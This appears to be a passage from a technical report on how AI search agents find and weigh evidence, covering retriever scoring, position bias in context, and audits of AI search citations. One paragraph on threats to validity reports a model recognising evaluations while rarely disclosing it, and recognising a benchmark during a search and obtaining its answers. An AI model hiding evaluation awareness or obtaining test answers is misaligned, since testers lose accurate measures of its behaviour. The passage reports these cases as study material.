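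Measuring the effect requires an experiment. In a further 4,800 runs, Xiao and colleagues varied whether the agent chose its documents or received random ones, and whether it decided when to stop or searched for a fixed ten rounds. They tested all four combinations. When they repeated a question, the effect of the agent's choice of documents was fairly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the effect of its decision to stop was much less so, at about 0.10. The differences between CESS estimates correlated weakly with the measured effect of document choice, at 0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other.

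### Threats to validity

Researchers often invent the facts in these tests so that models can't answer from memory, but the resulting documents can be very unlike real ones. Half the documents in Xiao and Yu's test have about 18 words or fewer, and the nine-word snippets often reveal the main claim, so an agent can learn it without opening the document. One-sentence documents also can't show whether an agent would overlook a crucial paragraph in a longer one.

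The measured size of an effect can depend heavily on the rules of the test. Claude Opus 5's order effect was 7, 36 and 26 points in three versions of Xiao and Yu's interface, which differed in how they enforced the search budget and built the first page. The estimated effect had the same direction for every model in all three versions, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

A more basic limitation is that CESS weights all sources equally. In the supplier's case, a pool of fifty favourable reviews and one insolvency filing averages (50 − 1)/51 = +0.96, while an agent that reads only reviews sees an average of +1. Under CESS, the agent's reading would count as an almost perfect sample, although it missed the one document that could change the decision. Ten copies of the same press release would also count as ten sources. Xiao and colleagues describe equal weighting as a convention,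 and their method allows other weights, but someone has to justify those weights before the search begins.

Agents that decline to choose can look more robust than they are. GLM-5's order effect was only 7.6 points, one of the smallest in Xiao and Yu's test. But with the misleading document first, it gave a definite answer in 8.6% of runs, and at least seven in eight of those answers were wrong. Leaving out the runs without an answer can also mislead. When Nemotron had the decisive passage in Pagadala and colleagues' test, it was right in 81% of the runs in which it gave a readable answer, but in only 41% of all runs. Testers should report accuracy both for all runs and for the runs with a readable answer.

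Language models usually grade the answers, and their mistakes matter most when one condition has more of them than the other. Xiao and Yu's graders scored at least 96.7% on cases with known grades, but an audit found that some grades were based on only the first 2,000 characters of an answer. Regrading 342 of these answers in full changed 35 grades. The rule for detecting a wrong choice also flagged some answers that only mentioned the wrong name. Removing the cases the researchers identified lowered Claude Opus 5's order effect from 26 to 23 points.

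Missing runs can leave even the direction of an effect uncertain. Claude Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that only 135 of its 200 pairs were complete. The order effect in those pairs was 9.6 points, but the effect over all 200 could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points, depending on how the missing runs would have turned out.

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank article, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes a run in which the model recognised the BrowseComp test while searching and obtained the answers. A paired comparison partly corrects for this, because suspicion that affects both runs equally largely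 cancels out when they are compared. It helps much less if the cue itself arouses suspicion, as an obviously false article at the top of the results might.

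## What the search tool makes easy to find

A document that never appears in search results can't affect the agent's answer, and whether it appears depends largely on how the search tool scores it. A typical tool scores each document by how well it matches the query and returns the few with the highest scores. Two scoring methods are common, and neither accounts for the decision the agent has to make.

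### How a search tool scores documents

The older method matches words. Its standard form, BM25, gives a document d the score

Σ_t IDF(t) × f(t)(k + 1) / [f(t) + k(1 − b + b|d|/L)].

The sum runs over the words t in the query. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, f(t) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length in the collection, and k and b are settings. In a document of average length with k = 1.2, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1 and ten occurrences multiply it by only 1.96, because each further occurrence adds less than the one before. A query word missing from the document adds nothing.

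Suppose the agent in the renewal case searches for the supplier's name and "reliable on-time delivery". The reviews contain most of these words. The insolvency filing contains at most the name, and if the court lists the company under a registered name that differs from its trading name, the filing scores zero.

Embedding retrieval, also called dense retrieval, doesn't need exact matches. A neural network turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The tool then compares the lists, often by their cosine similarity:

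cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

Here q · d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries with no simple meaning, but a simplified one might have two, the first for customer service and the second for legal proceedings. If the query is (4, 1), a review is (5, 1) and the filing is (1, 5), the review scores 21/21.02, or almost 1, and the filing scores 9/21.02, or 0.43. Fifty such reviews would all rank above the filing.

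A more accurate embedding wouldn't change this, because the score measures resemblance and the filing really is unlike the query. The filing's value of information depends on the payoffs of renewing and declining and on what the company already believes, and none of these appears in either formula. Web search engines add other signals, such as links and popularity, but those don't measure decision relevance either.

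A passage can be relevant to a query without resembling it. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes language models that judged passages in a standard search test. The models accepted 94 passages that human labelers had marked irrelevant. The researchers reread these and concluded that 89 did answer the query but didn't resemble it. That is their own judgment, but it suggests that some standard tests reward similarity too.

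Neither keyword search nor embedding search is always better. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, beat the keyword method BM25 on 12 of 14 test collections. But on Touché, a collection of arguments, BM25 scored 0.442 and the embedding model scored 0.238. *RARE* (2026) found that the advantage of embedding retrievers narrowed in finance, legal and patent collections, where many documents closely resemble each other. In finance and law, the top ten results seldom contained everything a question required. A court register full of near-identical filings is likely to cause the same difficulty.

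### Short, early, repeated and literal

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested whether embedding retrievers respond to features unrelated to whether a document contains the answer. They started with Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, such as where Albert Einstein studied. They turned each fact into a question and kept only questions that a single sentence in the article answered. They then moved that sentence or changed the text around it to build pairs of documents that differed mainly in one feature. Each comparison used 250 questions.

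| Feature | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Short length | The answering sentence alone | The answering sentence followed by other sentences from the article |
| Early mention | The answering sentence comes first | The answering sentence comes last |
| Repeated name | Two further sentences name the subject | Two further sentences don't name it |
| Literal match | The subject has the same name as in the query | The subject has another of its names |

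The researchers summarised each comparison with a paired t-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. A large value means the difference is consistent, but it does not measure how many places the difference is worth in a ranking. Length, literal matching and position had the strongest effects, and repetition mattered less.

Both documents in each of these pairs contain the answer, but a further test showed that the same preferences can lead retrievers to score a document without the answer above one that contains it. One document gave the subject's name twice, then a sentence that mentioned the subject without answering the question. The other contained the answer, with the same four sentences on an unrelated topic before and after it. For a question about the publisher of a video game, the first document mentioned only that the game had received mixed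 reviews, while the second named the publisher between passages about a town in Nigeria. Six retrievers each scored the document with the answer higher in at most 2.4% of pairs. Two others, ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B, which the researchers tried only on this test, did so in 7.6% and 8.0%.

Few real documents bury an answer in text about something else, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary searches. The researchers also examined 60 retrieval failures by hand and judged that document length contributed to 33, literal matching to 11, and position to only 2. For the insolvency filing, length and the registered name are therefore probably bigger obstacles than where it mentions the debts.

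Fayyaz and colleagues report that language models could do 34% worse with the documents retrievers preferred than with no documents. That figure comes from a version of the test in which the researchers added a sentence with a false answer to the preferred document. When the preferred document merely lacked the answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as they did with no document. With the document that contained the answer, they were right 93.6% and 88.0% of the time. A retriever's preferences can thus keep a model from getting the answer, but the models did much worse than they would have without searching only when the preferred document contained false information.

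The six main retrievers in these tests date from about 2021 to 2023. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten embedding models, most of them newer, for one of the four preferences. They divided documents into 20 parts and measured how well each model retrieved a document when the relevant passage was in each part. Their index of sensitivity is

1 − (lowest score) / (highest score),

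so 0 means that position makes no difference. The average was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.41 for those of about 1,500 to 2,000. The models varied widely. On the longest documents, Qwen3-Embedding-8B had an index of 0.34 and inf-retriever-v1 only 0.18, while NV-Embed-v2 reached 0.81 and, unusually, favoured the end of the document. The newer models therefore share the position fault to very different degrees. Zeng and colleagues did not test the preferences for short documents, repeated names and literal matches.

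Developers can reduce position bias through training. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models as retrievers on examples with the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end. All eight came to favour the position they had seen in training. Training on an even mixture of positions made them 56–87% less sensitive to where the relevant text appeared.

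### Whether rewording the query helps

An agent usually can't retrain its search tool, but it can reword its query. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword the questions from Fayyaz and colleagues' tests, then ran the reworded questions through six retrievers, five of them from the original comparison. The average t-statistic, ignoring sign, fell 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02.

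But a t-statistic can fall without any change in the underlying preference. Suppose a retriever scores short documents 0.10 higher on average, with a standard error of 0.01, so t is 10. If rewording makes the scores noisier and doubles the standard error, t falls to 5, even though short documents still score 0.10 higher.

Goyal and colleagues concluded that much of the improvement was of this kind. They found that after rewording, the correlation between the retrievers' scores and document length fell by 10%, but the correlation with repetition rose by 112% and the correlation with the answer's position rose by 373%, from a low base of 0.11. Rewording also had almost no effect when several features counted against the answer at once. On the test with the unrelated sentences, one retriever's success rate rose from 2.0% to 3.6%, and two others stayed at 0.0% and 0.8%.

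Another technique, HyDE, has the model write an imaginary document that would answer the question and then searches for real documents that resemble it. It lowered the average t-statistic by only 20%, but it raised success on the combined test to 20% for one retriever and to 2.8% and 4.0% for the other two. The best result, 26%, came from first training the model on the article the answer came from, which a searching agent couldn't do unless it had already found the article.

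### Searching past a poor first ranking

A poor first ranking matters less if the agent can recover with later searches. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ScholarCatalyst*, using a task where useful documents often don't resemble the question. They asked 184 computer scientists to review questions from the start of 207 of their own projects and to mark earlier papers that did or could have advanced the work. An agent has to find the papers marked for a given question among about 191,000. The marked papers were no more similar to the questions than related papers that the scientists had rejected.

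Given the question as written, the retriever Gemini Embedding 2 placed 70% of the target papers in its top 100. Two agents, running on GPT-4.1 and o3, used the same retriever but could write their own queries. The top 20 of their final lists included only 4% and 6% of the targets that the retriever had left out of its top 100. Their first search, which repeated the question, supplied about two-thirds of all the targets their searches returned.

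Later searches could help or hurt. In one run, o3 searched for a more specific idea about how diffusion models, a type of image generator, build up a picture, and found a paper that had ranked below 100. In another, GPT-4.1 moved on to general searches about transfer learning and never saw three targets that the retriever had placed in its top 30.

*ScholarCatalyst* also reports less encouraging results for rewording. With Gemini Embedding 2, HyDE lowered the share of targets in the top 20 from 40% to 23% or less on broad questions about a whole project, and from 42% to 22% or less on narrower ones. An imaginary document may help when the model can guess what the answer looks like, but is less likely to when nobody knows in advance which document will matter.

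GPT-4.1 and o3 are old models, which the researchers chose because their training data ended before any of the projects appeared in print. Newer agents do better on the broad questions. For projects published after its training data ended, GPT-5.6 Sol placed 47% of the targets in its top 20, compared with 41% for the retriever alone. Claude Fable 5.1 did equally well. On a set of projects from 2025, its searches returned 64% of the targets, while the retriever's top 100 contained 49%, so the searches found at least 15% of the targets outside that top 100. Those projects may have been in its training data, which could have helped it choose search terms. On the narrower questions, none of the five agents in this comparison beat the retriever.

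The test may make the problem look easier than it is. Most marked papers that weren't in a project's own bibliography came from a list that BM25 and an embedding retriever had produced, so the scientists had little chance to mark a useful paper that neither retriever could find.

### Which sites get through

Audits of commercial AI search have found that a small set of sites receives a large share of the citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 7,675 sites. The 25 most cited received 23.8% of the citations, and 59.1% of sites received only one. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an audit of more than 366,000 citations, in which OpenAI, Perplexity and Google chose different sources but all concentrated on a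 limited set.

Concentrated citations can be reasonable. Government sites received a third of the citations that went to the top 25, and they are often the right place to look. AI-generated text was a bigger worry among the less cited sites. Of the cited pages that the researchers could read, a detection tool classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Of the pages classified as AI-generated, 97.1% came from outside the top 25. The true figures may be higher, because the tool had missed nearly a third of the articles in a trial on sites known for AI-generated text.

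The language of the query also affects which sources appear. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, submitted the same 500 questions in English and Chinese. Google's AI overviews cited 5,341 sites across the two languages, but only 179 were cited in both. Baidu's Chinese overviews relied heavily on a few sites, including Baidu's own encyclopedia, and a single site received 27.1% of the references. Different sources often led to fairly similar answers, with median cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.81. But an English search about a supplier could still miss an important court record in another language.

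Some publishers use a robots.txt file to ask AI crawlers not to collect their pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. These figures suggest that reputable news is more likely than misinformation to be missing from an agent's search results. They don't show how much is missing, because a site that bars one crawler can still reach an agent through another company's search index.

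A paywall usually takes effect after the search, when the agent has a headline and snippet but can't open the article. Allaham and Diakopoulos's own software could read only 72.9% of the cited pages. Many of the others were PDFs or images, or had disappeared, so the figure doesn't measure paywalls, but it shows that a page that is easy to cite can be hard for a program to read. Court records can be even harder to reach, because many registers release them only through a search form that ordinary crawlers don't fill in.

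### Is this the agent's fault?

There is some merit to the objection that all this is a problem with search tools, since an agent can't be biased against a document it never received. In one *ScholarCatalyst* experiment, the researchers replaced some of the retriever's top 20 papers with targets it had missed. On the broad questions, the share of targets that Claude Fable ranked in its top five rose from 31% to 60%. The model could recognise many useful papers that the retriever had failed to return. The choice of tool matters too. GPT-4.1 encountered 46% of the targets when it searched with embeddings and only 8% when it searched for exact words.

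The agent also affects what a search finds, even with the same retriever. For projects published after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, GPT-5.6 Sol's searches on the broad questions returned 58% of the targets and GPT-4.1's returned 42%, because the two agents searched for different things.

In the supplier example's two-entry embedding, a query about customer service, (4, 1), scores the reviews almost 1 and the filing 0.43. A query about insolvency proceedings, (1, 4), scores the filing almost 1 and the reviews 0.43. Changing only the query moves the filing from the bottom of the list to the top. An agent can work out that a contract renewal depends on solvency, that court records don't read like reviews, and that the register may use another name for the company. If it searches only for customer experience, it is partly responsible for the resulting gap in its evidence.

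The agent isn't to blame for missing the filing if the search tool can't access the register. The agent can still tell the company that it couldn't check the court records.

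## Position in the context: why the beginning and the end weigh more

An agent may find and open the right document but make little use of it because of where the text sits in the context. When the agent in the renewal case writes its recommendation, the insolvency filing may have dozens of reviews on each side of it. In many experiments, language models used a document in the middle less reliably than the same document at the beginning or end. The effect is much smaller in large recent models than it was in 2023, and researchers disagree about its cause and how much it matters in practice.

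### Attention and the causal mask

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. Within each layer, attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. For token i, the model calculates a score s_ij for every token j that it can draw on, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

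A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token being processed takes in information from them in those proportions. The scores depend on content, so "debts" in a question can draw heavily on "insolvent" thousands of tokens earlier. In most models the scores also depend on distance, through a positional encoding that tends to give nearby tokens higher scores.

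Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, the model could look ahead in training to the token it is supposed to predict. The first token in the context can therefore draw only on itself, while the last can draw on the whole context. The model computes its next word from the last token's final list of numbers, so a document can affect the reply only if information from it reaches those numbers.

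### The dip in the middle, then and now

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a retriever ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers varied the position of the answering passage. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve.

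GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy at the worst position was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. It scored 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer, so it could usually use that passage when no others were present.

Liu and colleagues tested some simple explanations for the curve. To check whether the models were treating the order of the search results as a ranking by quality, they put the other passages in random order and said so in the prompt. The trend was the same. They also tried putting the question both before and after the documents, because the causal mask prevents a question at the end from influencing how the model processes the documents before it. This nearly solved a simpler task, finding a value in a long list of random codes, but it hardly changed the curve for the Wikipedia questions. Versions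 of the models with longer context windows gave almost the same curves as the originals.

The advantage for information at the beginning and end of the context is not universal. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with information near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with information in the middle than at the start.

Newer models have much flatter curves. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage test with 500 questions in each language. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions.

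| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The difference between the best and worst positions can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive one. With 500 questions, a difference of 2 points is only ten answers, and the largest models' English curves may be flat. These figures come from models that answered without long reasoning. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune to position effects. This may be because a model repeats the relevant facts as it reasons, which places them near the end of the context.

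Position still matters in other tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on which letter Li and colleagues gave the right option. *MGAL* (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on long documents and found the familiar dip in the middle when the missing text was a word or a paragraph. When it was a sentence, most models did best in the middle, which *MGAL* attributes to superficial cues such as overlapping words. An agent can also accumulate far more text in a long search than twenty short passages. Order can have much larger effects when agents choose which pages to open as they go, as Xiao and Yu showed by swapping search results.

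### Why the beginning would weigh more

Some researchers trace the curve to the structure of the network. Because of the causal mask, information from an early token can reach the last token by more routes than information from a later one. In a network with three tokens and two layers, token 1 can reach token 3 by three routes: it can pass to token 3 in the first layer, pass to it in the second, or go through token 2. Token 2 has two routes and token 3 has one. If every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can draw on, token 1's share of the final result is

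1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.61,

while token 2's is 0.28 and token 3's is 0.11. With a single layer, each would have had a third.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general formula for a long text. Let x be a token's relative position, from just above 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. After H layers, its influence on the last token is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!,

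where a value of 1 means an equal share. With one layer, every position has a value of 1. With three layers, the formula becomes (ln 1/x)²/2. A token one-hundredth of the way through the text has an influence of 4.605²/2, or about 10.6, and a token halfway through has 0.693²/2, or about 0.24. Adding up the shares, the first tenth of the text accounts for about 60% of the influence and the entire second half for about 3%.

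The formula assumes pure causal averaging, in which every token gives equal weight to everything it can draw on and keeps no separate copy of its own information. Equal weights are a good approximation for an untrained network, because its scores don't yet reflect content. But the formula predicts that influence declines from the beginning of the context, rather than following a U-shaped curve. Its predictions are also implausible for deep networks. With 24 layers, the influence at the midpoint would be about 10⁻²⁶ of an equal share, so the model could use almost nothing beyond the opening lines of its context.

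### Why the end would weigh more

Real networks avoid this partly through residual connections. Each layer adds its result to a token's existing list of numbers instead of replacing it, so some of the token's own information passes straight through. Chowdhury represents this by giving attention a weight α and the token's existing content a weight 1 − α. After H layers, a fraction (1 − α)^H of the last token's own information has bypassed attention entirely. The other influence is spread over the text as

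Σ_r C(H, r) α^r (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!,

where r runs from 1 to H and counts the layers in which the information passed through attention, and C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose those layers.

With three layers and α = 0.5, the last token gets 0.5³, or 12.5%, of all the influence through the direct route alone. In a context of 1,000 tokens, that is 125 times an equal share. Influence is 3.43 at x = 0.01, 0.67 at the midpoint and 0.375 just before the end. The middle has far more influence than under pure averaging, but influence still falls through the context until it jumps at the last token.

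The final token of a prompt usually belongs to the question or to a formatting marker, so a jump at that token alone can't explain why models make good use of the last document. Something else must spread the advantage to earlier tokens. Chowdhury compared untrained and trained versions of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer network, and found that after training the rise covered the last 10–15% of the text.

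Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change to each token would change the network's final output. The untrained network's profile closely matched the theory, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing the positional encoding made almost no difference. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one. After training, the ratio was about 1,000, so ordinary training had not removed the valley in the middle of the context. But Chowdhury doesn't claim that this measure predicts accuracy, and a model may still be able to copy a name from a passage that has little influence on its output.

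### Whether the first token takes over

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for networks made only of attention layers. They treated the causal mask as a graph of routes between tokens and showed that the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text contains, as long as the network's weights stay within fixed bounds. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this shift but doesn't prevent it.

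Deep models in actual use don't collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) disputes that depth alone makes this collapse inevitable. In its model, layer t gives attention a weight λ_t and the token's existing content, carried by the residual connection, a weight 1 − λ_t. The first token takes over if the sum of all the λ_t is infinite, but not if it is finite. If every layer uses λ = 0.5, the sum grows without limit and the collapse still occurs, so residual connections alone don't prevent it. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never exceeds 1 and later tokens keep some influence.

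No real model has infinitely many layers, so the comparison with measured influence is more informative than the theorem. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ_t for each layer of ten trained models and used these estimates to predict how influence varies with position. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. A distance of 0.62 means that the predicted influence would have to move, on average, by 62% of the text's length to match the measurements. The better predictions were often U-shaped. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens contributed to the rise at the end, which helps explain why the rise covers more than one token.

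Chowdhury objects that this argument is partly circular, because weights measured in trained models may already reflect what the models learned. The objection is fair if the aim is to separate structure from training, but it doesn't affect the predictions' accuracy for trained models. A bigger limitation for research on agents is that the main comparison used texts of only 256 tokens. Like Chowdhury, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence and left how it relates to wrong answers to later research.

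### What training contributes

The rival explanation is that models learn to favour the beginning and end of the context because their training rewards it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on tasks from psychological studies of memory. In one task, the model saw 64 nouns and had to repeat all of them in any order. In another, it had to repeat only the last one to seven nouns.

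Models that learned to repeat the whole list did so almost perfectly and tended to start from the beginning. Models that learned to repeat the last few items were more accurate on those nearest the end. When two sizes of GPT-2 learned both tasks together, their accuracy on the full list became U-shaped, higher at the beginning and end than in the middle. A larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, still recalled nearly everything after learning both tasks, but it started from either end. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the curve arises as models adapt to a mix of tasks, some requiring recent information and some requiring everything.

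Their own results indicate that a model's structure also matters. The whole-list task rewarded every position equally, yet it produced a preference for the beginning. A recurrent network, which processes items one at a time, showed the same preference, but T5, which can read the list in both directions, did not. In the GPT-2 models, the preference depended on attention sinks, parts of the network that give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. When the researchers disrupted the layers containing these sinks, the preference disappeared.

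A model can also learn a preference from how developers arrange documents in its training data. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, calculate what an ideal reader would learn from examples with one answering document among several distractors. Let r_j be the probability it gives to the answer being in place j. Then

log r_j = log π(j) + log [F_1(x_j) / F_0,j(x_j)] + c.

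Here π(j) is how often the answer was in position j during training. F_1(x_j) is how likely a document with the answer is to look like the document now in position j, and F_0,j(x_j) is how likely a distractor in that position is to look like that document. The constant c is the same for every position.

Developers often build training examples from search results, with the most convincing distractors first. Suppose 90% of documents that contain the answer look like good answers, compared with 60% of distractors in first place and 10% of those in twentieth and last place. An answering document is then 1.5 times as likely as a distractor to look good in first place, and 9 times as likely in last place. An ideal reader trained on these examples would learn to give the same good-looking document six times the odds of containing the answer when it came last. Like trust in search rank, this would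 be sensible in training but a mistake wherever the pattern didn't hold.

Ma and colleagues found the predicted shift in Vicuna-7B, an older open model. After training with distractors in search order, it had an accuracy of 53.3% when the answer came first in the context and 67.5% when it came last. After training with shuffled distractors, its accuracy was 62.2% and 65.3%, respectively.

### Telling the explanations apart

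Chowdhury measured a U-shaped pattern of influence in an untrained network, which counts against the idea that the pattern comes only from training. But an untrained network can't answer questions, so these measurements can't show whether the pattern causes errors.

Changing the training data changes the curve even when the architecture stays fixed. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match could be anywhere during training, the networks favoured the beginning, and more so with more layers, but their curve was not U-shaped. The U shape appeared when the match was always first or last in training and the network had a positional encoding.

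Training an existing model on texts with important facts in every position can also remove most of the dip. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reduced it this way in a 7-billion-parameter model, using long texts. Ma and colleagues put the answering document in a random place among 20 and trained each model to give the answer it had given when it saw that document alone. For Vicuna-7B, this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one GPU. On 735 new questions, accuracy with the answer in tenth place rose from 46.7% to 61.1%. The dip disappeared, although accuracy now rose steadily from 55.1% with the answer first to 65.7% with it last. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining slope to the positional encoding, and changing the encoding flattened it.

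The most likely explanation is therefore that a network's architecture biases it towards the beginning and end of the context, and that training determines how much this bias affects its answers. A more decisive experiment would train a large model from scratch on data in which every position mattered equally, then measure influence and accuracy at each position. If influence stayed U-shaped while accuracy was flat, the architectural bias would be real but mostly harmless. If accuracy still dipped in the middle, changing the architecture would be the better remedy. Chowdhury leaves such experiments to future work.

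### Whether position matters in real search results

Most of these experiments place one good document among poor ones and vary its position. Search results, however, may contain several useful passages or none, along with passages that look useful but mislead the model. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that position bias hardly affects accuracy under these conditions.

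To measure how misleading each irrelevant passage was, the researchers first showed a model the question and only that passage, told it to decline if the passage didn't contain an answer, and calculated the probability that it answered anyway. They counted a passage as a hard distractor if this probability exceeded 80%. With embedding retrievers, more than 60% of queries had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results. Better retrievers increased the number of both useful and misleading passages.

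A passage at the beginning or end of the context has more influence on the model, whether it helps or harms. In a controlled test with five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B was 80.8% accurate when the useful passage was first, 79.0% when it was second and 82.7% when it was last, a mild U-shaped pattern. Hard distractors misled it 36–44% of the time at the beginning or end, compared with 28–34% in the middle.

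Cuconasu and colleagues then tried several ways of ordering real search results. One put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model had made the best use of good passages. Another put them where distractors had done the least harm. The table shows accuracy with the top five passages from their strongest search system.

| Order | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| As ranked | 68.5% | 74.3% |
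| Reversed | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Random | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Best places for useful passages | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Least harmful places for distractors | 70.8% | 75.5% |

Only one comparison showed a significant difference between an order and a random one. With ten passages, one model and one retriever, the order designed for useful passages scored 71.0%, against 68.9% for shuffling. Among so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

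Benefits and harms can cancel in these averages. If moving the top passage to a favoured position changes 5% of answers, and the passage is helpful in 55% of those cases and misleading in 45%, accuracy rises by only 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 points. Cuconasu and colleagues' results are good evidence that reordering passages won't raise average accuracy much, but they don't show that order has no effect on individual answers.

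Their questions can also be answered with single facts, which the models had often learned in training. Without any passages, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 92.2% of the questions in one of the three test sets. A company's decision about its supplier is different, because the model is unlikely to have learned about the insolvency filing in training and may have only one document that reveals the problem.

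### A strong advantage for first place

*Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a setting with realistic distractors. Models answered questions about a picture using ten retrieved text passages, and the researchers varied only the position of the passage containing the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 45.2% of the time when that passage was first, 32.3% when it was fifth and 28.6% when it was last. Across three models and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher with that passage first than last. Even with 20 passages, only one of the six model and question-set combinations did better with the answer passage last than in the middle.

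When the researchers removed the picture and kept everything else the same, the gap was at least as large in all three combinations they tested, so the picture was not responsible. They had earlier reported that pictures amplified the bias, but withdrew the claim because the original comparison had also changed the questions.

A model might favour the first passage because it is usually the most relevant one. To test this, the researchers put the passage containing the answer last and reversed the order of the distractors. When the model took a wrong answer from a passage, it chose the least relevant distractor, now in first place, 73 times and the most relevant one, now in ninth place, 7 times. Adding a second passage with the answer helped little when the first passage already contained it. Accuracy was 50.8% with one such passage in first place and 53.8% with passages in first and last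 place. With passages in fifth and last place, it was 41.7%.

*Who is in the Spotlight* (2025), which also tested pictures and text, generally found a U-shaped curve instead. Positions differed by 2 to 11 points with three items, and by more as the number of items grew. Its test that mixed text and images used unrelated material as distractors, which may be easier to ignore than the convincing wrong passages in *Lost at the End*. The task also matters, because on Liu, Lin and colleagues' Wikipedia questions the models in *Lost at the End* favoured the first position over the last by only 5 to 7 points.

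The two Qwen results are hard to reconcile with a purely structural theory. Qwen 2.5 7B did slightly better with the useful passage last, while the related Qwen2.5-VL-7B did far better with it first. Both have a causal mask and residual connections, so the difference must come from something else, such as training, the prompt or the distractors. Developers therefore can't assume that the beginning and end are the best places for every model. The models in *Lost at the End* are small, and the gap fell from 16.5 points to 10.5 in a 32-billion-parameter version, so larger current models may be less affected.

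### Reordering, shuffling and trimming

An agent could compensate by moving important documents to the favoured places, but it would need to know which documents are important. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested this remedy using passages they knew contained the answer, on 254 questions for which that passage was already among the top ten. Moving it to first place raised accuracy from 47.6% to 50.8%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, while moving it to last place lowered accuracy to 42.1%. A good retriever often puts such a passage near the front anyway, so moving it to first place can help only a little. In the renewal case, the retriever would rank the reviews above the filing, so giving the best places to the highest-ranked documents would make the problem worse.

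Shuffling the documents doesn't require such knowledge. It prevents the same kind of source from always having the best position, though it doesn't help a model use the middle of its context. An agent can also answer several times with the documents in different orders, which means rereading them each time. If it recommends renewal in some orders and not in others, the company learns that the recommendation depends on order, even if nobody yet knows which answer is right.

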